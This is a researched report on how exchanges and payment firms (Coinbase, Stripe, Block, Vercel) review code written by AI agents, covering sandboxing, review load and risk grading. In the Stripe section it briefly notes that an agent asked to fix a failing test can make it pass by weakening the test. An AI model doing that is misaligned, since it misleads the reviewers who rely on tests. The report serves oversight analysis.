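# Human Review of Machine-Written Code in Exchanges and Payment Systems

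## Code review in exchanges and payment systems, and what changes when machines write the code

In code review, someone other than the author of a proposed software change reads and approves it. Companies that run exchanges and payment systems use code review, alongside automated tests, to keep defects out of production code, which runs the live service. The practice developed when people wrote code slowly enough for others to read it, but AI systems now write most of the new code at some of these companies, faster than the staff can read it. This shift happened quickly. *Robinhood Is Writing More Code with AI than Google or Microsoft* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the chief executive of the trading app Robinhood already put the AI-generated share of its new code at around half in July 2025.

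Machine-written code is code that an AI system produced, even if a person edited it afterwards. How much of it must a person still review, and is it safe to review only the parts where a mistake would be expensive?

### The systems and the code around them

The matching engine is the central program of an exchange. It receives orders to buy and sell, ranks them (usually by price, then by time of arrival) and pairs them into trades. After a trade, a clearing house works out what each side owes, commonly steps in between buyer and seller so that neither depends on the other's solvency, and holds collateral in case one of them fails to pay. A ledger records who owns and owes what. A payment processor carries a card or bank payment from a merchant to the banks involved and returns the approval or refusal. Cryptocurrency exchanges also hold keys, the secret numbers that control coins. Anyone who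 knows a coin's key can spend the coin, and no bank can reverse the transfer.

Each of these is a sensitive module, a part of the code where a defect could lose money, expose data or stop the service. The same companies also maintain help pages, marketing sites, internal dashboards and tools for their own developers, where most mistakes are only annoying. The boundary is not always clear, because sensitive modules can call code written for other purposes. A function that finds the last business day of the month may have been written for a dashboard, and if the nightly settlement run later calls it too, a careless edit to the dashboard code can delay payments.

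### One change, from request to rollback

Suppose a payment processor decides to refund the currency-conversion fee as well as the price when a shopper returns goods bought abroad. A product manager writes the request. A developer then writes the code or gives the task to an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. The agent edits the files, runs the tests, and tries again until they pass. Either way, the result is a pull request, which is a proposed change and a description of its purpose that the author submits for checking before the change enters the shared code.

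Automated tests run first. A test needs a test oracle, which is a way to determine the correct result, such as a written specification. Here the oracle might be a line in the request specifying a $102 refund for a $100 purchase with a $2 fee. Other tests check an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state of the system, such as debits equaling credits.

Now suppose the merchant's connection drops halfway and its software sends the refund request a second time. If the new code pays the fee again, the shopper gets $2 too much. Both payments have a matching debit and credit, so the invariant holds, and every test passes unless somebody wrote one for repeated requests. A reviewer who knows that merchants' systems resend requests has a fair chance of seeing the problem, but one who doesn't will probably approve the change.

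The reviewer reads the changed lines and leaves comments, the author revises, and the reviewer eventually approves. The company then merges the pull request, which adds the change to the shared code used to build the live service. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta, the owner of Facebook, then releases new code in stages, starting with a small part of the service. Meta's engineers watch the logs for signs of trouble and, if they find any, restore the old version, which is called a rollback. A revert instead undoes the merged change in the shared code, and researchers often count reverts as a rough sign that changes were bad.

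An escaped defect is one that gets past every check and reaches production. In a social network, staged release limits the harm from such a defect, and rollback mostly ends it. In finance, rolling back the program does not reverse the payments it has already made. The processor in the example would have to recover thousands of $2 overpayments, and a cryptocurrency exchange that has signed a transfer to a stranger may have no remedy. Technology companies' reports that fast rollback makes lighter review tolerable therefore apply only partly to ledgers and key storage.

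### What review is for

Code review has several purposes besides finding defects. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists improving the code, passing on knowledge, keeping the team aware of what is changing and sharing ownership of the result. When a ledger stops balancing, it matters a good deal whether a second person has read the code that changed.

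Financial companies also use code review to separate duties. A developer who could write and release a change alone could add a line that sends a small part of each payment to a private account. If a second person has to approve the change, this fraud requires two people. Machine-written code complicates this control, because a developer can ask an agent for a change and then approve it. The author and the reviewer are then formally different, but only one person has been involved.

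Review also establishes who is accountable, because the approval records the reviewer's name. Firms and regulators disagree about who should answer for harm that an AI system causes. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 38% of financial regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated firm, compared with 18% of firms. The largest group of firms, 35%, preferred to decide case by case.

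Better tests can take over some of the search for defects, but they do little for review's other purposes, and there are signs that machine writing is weakening those. Newman and colleagues, at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed developers at one large software company about what had changed since AI-assisted writing arrived. 62% agreed that review felt less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. An author who cannot explain or justify their own change is a weak second check on it, and 49% said they now met such authors more often, against 26% who met them less often.

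### More changes, the same hours

The amount of code awaiting review has grown quickly. Adams and colleagues report that at Meta, the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year and the number of lines in each human-submitted change rose 105.9%. If both figures cover the same set of changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines as a year before (1.51 × 2.06 ≈ 3.1). Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

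Reviewers' hours have no comparable source of growth. The median developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues spends six to ten hours a week on review, and 56% said keeping up with the volume had become harder, while 22% said it had become easier. Only 9% of the developers they wrote to gave usable answers, so people with grievances about review may be over-represented. Developers also do not want to spend more time on review. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites earlier research in which developers said they would ideally spend about 7% of their time on it, or just under three hours of a forty-hour week.

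Figures from outside these two companies support the same conclusion, though many come from firms with something to sell. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports that GitHub counted more than 17 million pull requests a month from AI agents in June 2026. It also cites Faros AI, a seller of developer analytics, which compared each of its client organisations at its lowest and highest use of AI. At the highest, median time in review was 441.5% longer, and 31.3% more pull requests were merged without review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey, paid for by a vendor of AI review tools, in which 45% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

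Economists have found a similar bottleneck. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared AI's effect on writing code with its effect on the software companies release, and found that much of the gain in writing code does not carry over to releases. The paper puts the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25, which is low. A company whose AI writes far more code while its people work the same hours should therefore expect to ship only somewhat more software.

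None of this evidence comes from an exchange or a payment company. The broadest source on finance is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which contains the accountability survey discussed above. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the centre surveyed 628 organisations: 203 financial technology firms, 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators and central banks. Software development was the industry's most mature use of AI, with about 42% of firms having fully deployed AI for it and another 33% piloting or developing it.

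The centre's researchers also make the much stronger claim that the volume and speed of machine-written code make traditional manual reviews "increasingly ineffective" or, as they write later, "near impossible". This is better read as their judgement than as a finding, though people in the industry have begun to quote it as one, because the researchers attach no survey figure to it. The nearest figure is the 51% of respondents who named "loss of human oversight and collective forgetting" among the main risks of AI. That answer is about the wider risk that an organisation which automates its processes may forget how to run them by hand in a crisis, so a firm could worry about it without having any trouble reviewing code.

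The survey was also voluntary and based on self-assessment, and smaller institutions make up a relatively high share of the sample. It is good evidence that machine-written code is common in finance, but it provides little evidence of how well institutions review that code.

People who work more closely with exchanges and payments share this worry, but they offer no measurements. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the industry's trade body, warns that wide use of AI, including coding agents, creates resilience and operational risks. Yadav (2026), in *AI-assisted code creates new kinds of risk for payment infrastructure*, argues that banks and processors need new methods of checking because developers can now rewrite payment code faster than anyone can show it is reliable. Bulda and Degtiarenko (2026), in *Safeguarding Operational Resilience in the Era of AI-assisted Coding*, argue that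 developers of regulated systems should not produce code faster than they can consciously review it. They add that informal prompts are starting to replace written specifications, which leaves testers without an oracle, the reference they use to judge whether results are correct. Their employer, Exactpro, sells software testing, but their point about specifications still holds. In the refund example, the tests were only as accurate as the sentence that stated the right amount.

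### When a review pays for itself

Two simple formulas help to show what is at stake. Both are illustrations, and the numbers in them are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

Let p be the chance that a change contains a defect which passed the tests, d the detection rate (the share of defects present in reviewed changes that reviewers find), L the loss if the defect escapes, and c the cost of the review. Reviewing the change pays when

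p × d × L > c.

With p = 0.5%, d = 30% and c = $100, the break-even loss is 100 / (0.005 × 0.3), or about $67,000. A mislabelled chart on an internal dashboard will never cost that much, but a ledger fault can within minutes. This is the economic case for reviewing some changes and not others.

However, L is an average, and in finance rare disasters can dominate an average. If one escaped defect in a thousand costs $100 million and the other 999 cost nothing, the average loss is $100,000, and review is worth its cost for every change in that group, including the harmless ones. But nobody knows beforehand which group a change belongs to. The formula also leaves out whatever review contributes to shared knowledge, separation of duties and accountability.

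The second formula concerns what happens when a company stops reviewing part of its code. If a share s of all defects lies in code that nobody reviews, and reviewers find a share d of the rest, the share that escapes is

1 − (1 − s) × d.

With s = 20% and d = 50%, 60% of defects escape, compared with 50% if people review everything. This comparison assumes that reviewers are equally good at finding defects in both cases, which is doubtful given the pressure on their time. If reviewing everything tires them so much that they find only 40% of defects, full review also lets 60% escape. If skipping the safe changes gives them time to find 62.5% of the defects in the rest, selective review lets 50% escape, the same as full review with d = 50%. Which policy is better therefore depends largely on how much the detection rate changes with workload and how low a company can keep s.

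Adams and colleagues describe a model at Meta that scores each change by how likely it is to cause a production incident. In one example setting, it flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that go on to cause an incident. A company that had people read only the flagged changes would leave 40% of the incident-causing ones unread. If reviewers caught half of those they did read (d = 50%), 70% of all incident-causing changes would escape. Meta does not rely on the score alone, and its changes are not payment code, but the example suggests that s = 20% may be optimistic for a company that reviews very little.

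### Three positions

One position is that a person should review everything. Newman and colleagues cite guidelines from OWASP, a software security foundation, and Debian, a volunteer-built operating system, that require human review of every pull request for reasons of security and responsibility. Stripe, a payment processor, has a person approve each of the many changes its AI agents produce. The rule is clear and easy to audit, and it keeps s at zero. But a reviewer with too many pull requests may rubber-stamp them, approving changes without examining them, which satisfies the rule while d falls towards zero.

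Under risk-based review, a company requires human review only for changes that it classes as high-risk. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange where AI writes most of the new code, adjusts its review to the sensitivity of the code. Meta's system passes changes through a series of filters and accepts those that pass without human review. Engineers reverted these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. This comparison cannot show that skipping human review did no harm, because the filters select the safest changes, which would have done better than the rest under any kind of review. Meta also excludes some code from its automated review of human-written changes, including code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on companies' financial reporting. At a payment company, that exclusion could cover much of the most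 important code.

The remaining position is that machines should review the code. StrongDM, a company that makes access-control software, instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." By the first formula, a machine review that cost $1 and found the same 30% of defects would pay for itself once the loss passed about $670. Whether machines do find that share is an open question, particularly when the reviewer has the same blind spots as the writer. In the survey that Kerner describes, 47% of respondents said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review had no less trouble keeping up with the volume than those who did not, and if anything slightly more, possibly because the most overloaded developers adopt the tools first.

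## Coinbase: review graded by the sensitivity of the code

Between August 2025 and November 2026, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase reported that AI went from writing about a third of the company's new code to contributing to nearly all of it. Throughout, they have said that code that could lose money gets more scrutiny than other code, but they have been less clear about how little scrutiny the rest gets.

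### From a third of new code to nearly all of it

In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, said AI wrote about a third of the company's code and wanted to reach 50% by the end of the quarter. That month he also ordered staff to start using AI tools and fired some who did not. By early September, AI's share had reached about 40% of the code written each day, according to The Block's *Brian Armstrong says about 40% of Coinbase's daily code is AI-generated* (2025). Protos' *Coinbase thinks vibe-coding 50% of its platform is a good idea* quotes him as saying that people must review and understand AI-generated code, and that not all areas of the business can use it.

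In July 2026, Coinbase's Rob Witoff put the share of code written "by or with" AI at 95% to 100%. This is hard to reconcile with Armstrong's limit. If Witoff's figure covers the whole company, any areas that still exclude AI produce at most 5% of the new code. Either those areas have shrunk or Witoff counts code as written "with" AI even when AI helped very little.

In *Tools for Developer Productivity at Coinbase*, an August 2025 post on the company's blog, Cesmat and Venkatramani reported that teams that built screens, worked on less sensitive data or wrote tests adopted AI tools fastest. They saw no comparable gain in productivity in cloud infrastructure or in "complex and system-critical exchange systems". These differences have probably shrunk since then. A February 2026 post on Coinbase's engineering blog described how a team had used AI to build an invoicing product for businesses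 in weeks instead of months.

### What the percentages count

Armstrong's 40% was a share of each day's new code. A company can reach that figure even if people wrote nearly all the code that runs its service, so headlines about AI writing half of Coinbase's platform exaggerated.

The share of code attributed to AI also depends on the unit counted. Kyle Cesmat, who leads the team that equips Coinbase's developers with AI, said on the Syntax podcast episode *Is Coinbase Really Writing Half Their Code With AI?* (2025) that the 40% counted lines added or deleted. Cursor, whose coding tool Coinbase uses, counts pull requests instead and reports that agents create 75% of Coinbase's. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing the size of the changes. If agents open 75 pull requests of 10 lines each and people open 25 of 200 lines each, agents have made 75% of the pull requests but written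 only 13% of the lines (750 of 5,750). If the sizes are swapped, agents have written 98% of the lines.

"Written by AI" can also describe different ways of working. Cesmat said some developers at Coinbase let the tool complete code as they type, while others hand a whole task to an agent. This difference matters more for review than the percentage does. A developer who accepts completions has seen the code before anyone reviews it, but when an agent writes the code, the reviewer may be the first person to read it. Witoff's "by or with" combines the two, and may also include code that a person wrote by hand and an AI system only tested.

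The percentages also reveal little about what the code does. Cesmat said tests made up much of the early machine-written code, and that by October 2025 about 60% of the machine-written code was in TypeScript, the language Coinbase uses for its screens. The wallet team builds hundreds of prototypes for colleagues to try, and develops only the successful ones into products. If the company's figures include such prototypes, they probably overstate AI's share of production code.

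Similar confusion arose at Anthropic, an AI developer. In March 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, articles reported him as saying this was already true at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the articles summarized Amodei's words reasonably, but that the claim was probably false at the time.

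Cesmat and Venkatramani write that they measured the percentage "for lack of a better metric" and were moving to counting tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Token counts would measure how much staff use the tools. A customer of the exchange would learn more from the share of production code that no person has read, which Coinbase has not published.

### Which code AI tools may work on

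Cesmat and Venkatramani also admit that "a growing use of AI in development increases bugs". They do not say by how much, or whether the bugs reached customers. More code would bring more bugs even if each line were as good as before, so the admission does not show that machine-written code is worse than human code. It is still useful because it went against their interest as engineers whose job was to spread these tools.

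Coinbase's response was a "repository sensitivity matrix". A repository is a store of related code, such as the code for one service, and usually has a team that owns it. The matrix sets out criteria that the owners must meet before AI tools may work on their code. In this description, it controls where AI may write rather than how closely people review each repository. The control was still in place in May 2026. In *Coding Had a Concurrency Problem*, Rodi and Wolf describe Mux, an internal tool that lets an engineer run several agents at once. They say Coinbase built it in-house partly because connecting an outside tool to its "repo sensitivity controls" would have taken significant security work.

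On the podcast, Cesmat said the requirements include test coverage (the share of the code that the tests run), deployment frequency, and scores on internal quality scorecards. These are plausible signs that a team will notice mistakes early and can fix them quickly. However, Cesmat recalled that teams that fell short wrote many tests to meet the requirements, often with the same AI tools, and conceded that high coverage does not make tests accurate. In the earlier refund example, one test could run every line of the code and still miss the double payment.

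Grading whole repositories can also miss dependencies between them. A dashboard repository will probably be rated low-risk even if the settlement run uses a date function from it.

### How closely people read the result

Coinbase says that people review its cryptographic code line by line, that work on internal prototypes is fully automated, and that core systems fall in between. Line-by-line review makes sense for cryptography because a mistake there can expose the keys that control customers' coins. Core systems presumably include the matching engine and the ledger, but "in between" is vague enough to cover anything from two people reading the whole change to one person skimming a summary.

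The most detailed account comes from the team behind Coinbase Wallet, an app in which customers hold their own keys. Chintan Turakhia, who leads its product engineering, described the team's methods at a 2026 conference run by Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems. A tool called SAIL reviews each pull request for security problems and grades its risk, so two changes to the same repository can get different treatment. (Vercel, a web-hosting company, also grades individual changes.)

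According to ZenML's *Transforming Product Development with AI-First Workflows and Agent Orchestration* (2026), a summary of the talk, the grades run from Z, for changes to documentation or on-screen text, up to A5, for anything that touches the movement of money. A5 changes always get human review and testing. For the grades in between, "councils" of AI agents check the code for faults. A pull request used to need two to four human reviewers and now needs one, alongside SAIL and its supporting agents. Security review time has fallen from three days to five minutes.

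ZenML's account suggests that at least one person reviews every change. Arize's *How Coinbase Wallet built an agent-first product development lifecycle*, the host's write-up of the same talk, leaves this less clear, because lower-risk changes "can move through agent review councils" while engineers concentrate on the places where failure would matter most. ZenML also reports 73% more pull requests merged "without human intervention", whereas Arize reports a 73% increase in those merged "without human implementation work", which implies only that nobody wrote them by hand. Arize's version is more likely to be right, because ZenML's wording implies that nobody looked at these changes, contradicting its own description of the one-reviewer rule.

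But a human reviewer may approve a change without reading the code. Instead of the usual display of changed lines, SAIL gives engineers a report on the risks of merging and the places that need attention. Forge, the team's coding agent, returns a working version of the app for the developer to try while other agents check the code. Turakhia argues that agents now write code competently, so people should concentrate on what to build and whether the result works.

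Trying out the product will catch some defects that reading the code would miss, particularly on a phone screen. It is less likely to catch defects like the one in the refund example. A reviewer who returns a $100 purchase in a test version and sees $102 arrive has every reason to approve, unless they also think to cut the connection halfway through. Changes in the lowest grade can also be riskier than they look. A wallet app may include instructions on which network to use when sending coins, and customers who follow a wrong instruction could lose their coins.

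The number of changes pushes people towards lighter review. Rodi and Wolf report that in April 2026 engineers who used Mux merged 39.6 pull requests each, against a baseline of 11.4, though they note that these engineers were probably more productive to begin with. Linear, which sells project-management software, describes a Coinbase training session that produced more than 500 pull requests in fifteen minutes. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take more than 83 hours.

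Cesmat had said in October 2025 that a developer could now produce three pull requests a day but that reviewing them was as painful as ever. He hoped AI could do 30% to 40% of the review work, starting with the first round of comments. Lenny's Newsletter's *How Coinbase scaled AI to 1,000+ engineers* reports that Turakhia's team has since cut review times from 150 hours to 15. Shorter queues could explain much of that drop, but so could reviewers reading less of the code.

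### "Every change" and "every line"

Coinbase made two broad statements about review in November 2026. On 7 November, Armstrong wrote on X about a personal dashboard where he reviews work that AI agents have prepared. EconoTimes' *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong Uses Personal Dashboard to Review AI Agent Work* (2026) reports that he said every change still gets human review and security checks. Later that month, EconoTimes' *Coinbase Says AI Agents Review Every Line Before Code Deployment* (2026) reported that the company said dedicated agents read all code before it goes live.

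The statements are compatible, because a person can approve a change even if only agents have read every line of it. They also differ in scope, since Armstrong was describing his own way of working and did not say that the rest of Coinbase had adopted it. "Every change" may therefore mean only the changes that pass through his dashboard. If he meant every change at the company, including internal prototypes, his statement conflicts with the full automation of those prototypes. He can also review proposed product changes without reading code, because the dashboard lets him judge them from screenshots and demo videos.

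Armstrong has also said that many of the pull requests in his AI workflow need major changes. This is mildly reassuring about the human check, since a reviewer who often sends work back is not rubber-stamping it. But it also raises doubts about the agents, because he finds much of their work unfit to merge even though some of them already write tests and follow up on review comments. Some of his objections may concern taste and design, however, and those are weak evidence of how many defects the agents leave in a ledger.

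On this evidence, Coinbase seems to have a person review every production change, but vary how deeply that person looks. It therefore probably does not practise risk-based review in the strict sense, where only high-risk changes need a human reviewer. Internal prototypes, which are not production code, are the clear exception to human review, and the wallet team's lower-risk changes may be another.

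If reviewers approve low-risk changes after watching a video, they may catch almost none of the defects, and nearly as many would escape as with no human review.

It is also unclear from the published accounts whether separation of duties is preserved. In the workflow that Rodi and Wolf call typical, one engineer directs three or four agents, reviews what each produces, and merges it. If that engineer is also the "one human reviewer" in ZenML's account, a single person can put a change into the shared code. Duties remain separate if a colleague must also approve the change.

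### The critics and the missing figures

Armstrong's 40% announcement drew strong criticism. Larry Lyu, who founded the decentralised exchange Dango, called it "a giant red flag for any security-sensitive business", and CryptoSlate's *Coinbase CEO reveals 40% of the company's code is AI generated* put the phrase in its headline. Cryptonewz's *AI Coding Tool Used by Coinbase Exposes Firms to Self-Spreading Malware* reports more criticism. Jonathan Aldrich, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, called the policy "insane" and said he would not trust Coinbase with his money. Alex Pilař, a Bitcoin advocate, argued that a company holding so many customers' coins should put security ahead of AI-use targets. The article is mainly about a weakness in one of Coinbase's coding tools that attackers could use to spread malware between companies.

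Coinbase replies that people remain responsible. Armstrong pointed to review and to the areas where staff could not use AI. Cesmat said the company always labels AI's contributions, that AI should never make the final decision, and that developers answer for the code they submit. He and Venkatramani also attributed shipped bugs to people rather than tools.

Pilař's objection is the most persuasive, because a target for AI's share rewards volume whether or not anyone has time to check it. But the critics had no figures on defects, and the reply does not settle the matter either, because holding developers responsible for a change does not help them find the defects in it. The reply also relied on the areas closed to AI, which now seem small, judging by Witoff's later figure.

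Coinbase's outage of 7 May 2026 does not support the critics' case. In its postmortem, the company attributed the outage to overheating at Amazon's cloud service, and the slow recovery to a matching engine tied to the failed site and a fault in an Amazon messaging service. A careful reviewer might have questioned the dependence on one site, but nothing in Coinbase's summary links that dependence to machine-written code.

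Coinbase has not published the matrix's full criteria or the scores owners must reach. Nor has it said what share of changes falls into each grade, how many defects escape review in each, or how often SAIL gives a dangerous change a low grade. Its engineering posts from December 2025 to early June 2026 cover the outage and the speed of AI-assisted work, but none is about defect rates by grade or incidents that began in low-risk code. The company probably has much of the raw data, since Cesmat and Venkatramani describe monthly reports to engineering leaders that include bugs, incidents and AI use.

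## Stripe: a human approves every machine-written change

Coinbase varies its review with the sensitivity of the code, but the payment processor Stripe has a person review every change, whether a human or a machine wrote it. A lot of money depends on that code. Mehta and Samant (2026), in *How Stripe uses graph search and state machines*, put the payments that passed through Stripe's databases in 2025 at $1.9 trillion, or about $3.6 million a minute. Some of the changes come from "minions", AI agents that Stripe built to complete coding tasks from start to finish without supervision.

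### From a Slack message to a pull request

The engineer Alistair Gray described Stripe's process in *Minions*, a two-part account published in February 2026. An engineer usually starts a minion from Slack, a workplace chat program, by tagging it in the thread where colleagues are discussing a change. The minion can read the whole thread and any pages it links to. Its instructions consist of "Implement this task completely" and the text of the message, according to *How Stripe's AI 'Minions' Ship 1,300 PRs Weekly from a Slack Emoji* (Vo, 2026), a write-up of an interview with the Stripe engineer Steve Kaliski.

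Each minion works on its own "devbox", the same kind of cloud machine Stripe's engineers use, loaded with the company's code. The second part of Stripe's *Minions* explains that devboxes run in a test environment without real user data, production services or unrestricted internet access. Any mistake can therefore damage only one replaceable machine, so Stripe lets minions act without asking permission at each step. They can also use internal tools, for example to search the code or read a ticket. By default they get a small selection of the nearly 500 available, and a separate security control stops them from using the tools destructively.

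The work follows a "blueprint", a sequence of steps that Stripe has fixed in code. In some steps, such as "Implement task" and "Fix CI failures" (CI, or continuous integration, is the automated testing of each change), the agent decides what to do. Other steps are deterministic, meaning an ordinary program does the same thing every time. These include running linters, which check style and look for common mistakes, and sending the finished change for testing. Because these steps are fixed, a minion cannot skip the linters, which an agent left to itself might forget to run.

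The linters take less than five seconds. Stripe then runs the relevant tests from more than three million. (*Inside Stripe's software factory*, a profile by the software vendor Port, says another Stripe team counts about 1.2 million "test units", possibly because it uses a different unit.) The system applies automatic fixes for the failures that have them. The minion gets one attempt at fixing the rest, and a second round of tests follows. Stripe never runs a third round, because each one takes time and computing power and it expects diminishing returns.

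The work then goes to the engineer who asked for it. If that engineer is satisfied with the code, they open a pull request and ask another Stripe engineer to review it. If not, they can give the minion further instructions or finish the job by hand.

This preserves the separation of duties. Coinbase's published accounts leave open whether its process does too. However, Vo reports that product managers, designers and customer-facing staff can also start minions. If the person who made the request cannot read code, the second engineer may be the only person who reads the change.

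### Problems caught before review

The devbox protects Stripe only while the agent is working. An agent that misunderstood its task could delete customer records or send real refunds from a machine with production access, but on a devbox it can only damage a copy. If the agent writes a faulty deletion command into the code itself, the live service will run it with full access after the merge, so someone has to notice it before then.

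The tests catch changes that break behaviour someone has already written a test for. At a company with millions of tests, this covers a lot and makes the reviewer's job more realistic. Vo argues that without strong testing and a way to undo releases, a reviewer would have little reason to trust a plausible-looking change to such a huge codebase.

After the merge, Stripe also uses "synthetics", which are automated imitations of real use, and blue-green deployment, which keeps the old version ready so that engineers can switch back to it. These safeguards can shorten how long a defect stays in production, but they cannot recall payments.

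### What is left to the reviewer

A minion can correctly implement a request that is itself wrong. Suppose someone in the earlier refund example asks on Slack to refund the currency-conversion fee to every shopper, but the processor's contract with one bank lets that bank keep the fee. The minion writes code that refunds the fee and tests that expect the refund, so all the tests pass. Gray writes that Stripe's code must respect many obligations to financial institutions and regulators. Few of these are likely to come up in a chat thread, so catching the mistake depends on a reviewer who knows the contract.

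A test may also be missing. Three million tests will not reveal the double payment in the original example if none of them repeats the request. Minions write both code and tests from the same message, so a case that the message leaves out will often be missing from the tests too. The reviewer should also read changes to existing tests closely, because an agent told to fix a failing test can make it pass by weakening it.

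The third difficulty is that a change can harm another system. Stripe runs only the tests that its software selects as relevant, and these may not cover a settlement program that reads refund records. If the affected system belongs to a bank, Stripe may have no test for it. The devbox contains no real user data, which makes it safe but also hides defects that appear only with unusual real records.

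The kind of work minions do reduces these risks somewhat. InfoQ's *Stripe Engineers Deploy Minions, Autonomous Agents Producing Thousands of Pull Requests Weekly* reports that they perform best on well-defined tasks, such as changing configuration settings, upgrading dependencies (outside code that a program relies on) and minor refactoring, which tidies code without changing what it does. The requirement is usually clear in such cases, but the change can still be hard to judge. A dependency upgrade may show the reviewer only a new version number while adding thousands of lines that nobody at Stripe has read.

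### How many hours of review

Stripe has published two easily confused counts of machine-written changes. The first covers pull requests from minions. In February 2026 Stripe was merging more than 1,300 of these a week, up from more than 1,000 ten days earlier, and none of the 1,300 contained human-written code.

The second count comes from Stripe's keynote *Advancing developer craft*. Michelle Bu, the company's head of developer experience, said staff created over 57,000 pull requests with help from AI coding assistants in March 2026. That was 140% more than three months before. Bu described these as "beyond" the minions' pull requests, so the figure appears to exclude them. It also counts requests created rather than merged, and a person may have written much of the code. At their February pace, minions would have merged about 5,800 pull requests in March, roughly a tenth of Bu's figure.

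If reviewing each of the 57,000 took 10 minutes, the total for the month would be

57,000 × 10 ÷ 60 = 9,500 hours.

At 30 minutes each, the reviews would take 28,500 hours. March 2026 had 22 working days, so Stripe would need 54 people reviewing code for eight hours every working day at the faster pace, or 162 at the slower one. But the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed typically spend about eight hours a week on review. At that rate, Stripe would need about 270 reviewers at the faster pace or 810 at the slower one.

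Stripe does not publish how many engineers it has. If it had 3,000, a number chosen only for illustration, 28,500 hours would come to about two hours a week each. Engineers would then have had time to read every change carefully in March, but they would not have it for long if the load kept growing at the same rate. Another rise of 140% would bring the load to about five hours a week, and one more to about twelve.

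The true load could be lower, because some pull requests are trivial and others never reach a reviewer. It could also be higher, because the sum leaves out the minions' changes and everything people wrote without AI. Agents may also make each review longer. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision, which means reading at least part of the change again. Kaliski also expects that review may become the scarce resource at Stripe.

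### What Stripe has not published

Stripe has published neither its reviewers' detection rate nor the time they spend on each change, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection the rule provides. On the first section's assumptions (p = 0.5% and d = 30%), the 57,000 changes would contain 285 defects that passed the tests, and reviewers would find about 86 of them. At 30 minutes a change, they would spend 333 hours reading for each defect found. If they found only 5% of the defects, they would catch about 14 and spend 2,000 hours on each, and Stripe could still truthfully say that a person had approved every change. A 5% detection rate is a real possibility if overloaded reviewers approve changes without reading them carefully.

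Review time also depends on the mix of changes, which Stripe has not broken down. Bu started a minion on stage to remove a "public preview" label from a page of documentation, a change that anyone could check in seconds. If most of the minions' work is like this, even ten minutes per change is too high an estimate, and reviewers have more time for code that moves money. If much of it touches payments, thirty minutes may be too low.

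There are signs that Stripe reviews some changes more closely than others. Background Agents' *Stripe Minions* (2026), the summary of Gray's talk on 6 May 2026, reports that agents write thousands of pull requests a week and that people still review the code. It also lists risk profiles and code ownership among the things that matter when people review agents' work. Stripe may therefore ask for closer reading, or for a reviewer from the team that owns the code, when a change is risky. That would bring its practice closer to Coinbase's, though a person would still approve every change.

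### Block's Builderbot

Block, which owns the payment businesses Square and Cash App, has a similar system called Builderbot. Both systems derive from goose, an open-source agent that Block developed, and Stripe built minions on a modified copy of it. Staff give Builderbot a task in Slack, and it writes the code, opens a pull request, monitors the tests and revises the code. It has no access to customer data or payment information.

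Block (2026) announced on 17 June that Builderbot was merging about 1,500 pull requests a week, or about 15% of Block's production code changes, which implies a total of about 10,000 changes a week. The announcement does not make clear who approves Builderbot's changes, saying only, "Humans step in where humans add the most value."

In *Protecting Our Systems with Intelligence*, a more specific engineering post from Block that April, Joah Gerstenberg writes that AI agents do the initial analysis and people provide "the final stamp of approval". The team that owns a module can write checks for it, such as one for compliance with the card industry's security rules in the payments code. A separate agent runs each check, alongside company-wide checks, and the system combines the findings into one report. Agents also read about past incidents and propose new checks, which people review.

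A person approves the change at both companies, but at Block machines review it first. Their reports could save the reviewer from searching for suspicious lines. But the reviewer might also take a clean report to mean that there is nothing left to find.

Gerstenberg argues that no single engineer can hold Block's full system in their head any more, but that an automated reviewer can. If no engineer can, the person giving final approval is badly placed to notice that a change will harm another system, which ordinary tests are also bad at catching. Builderbot may make this harder, because it lets a Cash App engineer change a Square service they have never worked on, and that engineer is unlikely to recognise a subtle mistake in the result. A reviewer from the team that owns the service might, but Block's two accounts do not say that the approver must come from that team, or that engineers are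 barred from approving changes they requested.

Block also has fewer people per team to approve changes. *What Happens When a Public Company Goes All In on AI* (2026), a16z's introduction to an interview with Block executive Owen Jennings, describes a restructuring of more than 40% of the workforce, after which teams of three do the work that teams of 14 used to do. If a team of three produces as many changes as the 14 did and reviews them itself, each member has nearly five times as many to approve.

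Faye, in *Block Builderlab Launch Event 2026* (November 2026), described Block's agents as "named, auditable teammates". Names make it easier to trace a faulty change to the agent that wrote it, but not to tell how carefully a person read the change before approving it. Neither Stripe nor Block has published a detection rate for its reviewers.

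## Vercel: a trial of merging low-risk changes without human review

Vercel, a web-hosting company, let an AI system approve low-risk changes to one of its largest codebases and counted how many its engineers later had to undo. The code ran Vercel's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow, customer dashboards and internal tools. Exchanges and payment companies maintain a lot of similar code, although Vercel's codebase contained no matching engine or bank ledger. Vercel published results for changes merged with and without human review, whereas Coinbase and Stripe have described how they review changes but not published how many defects get through.

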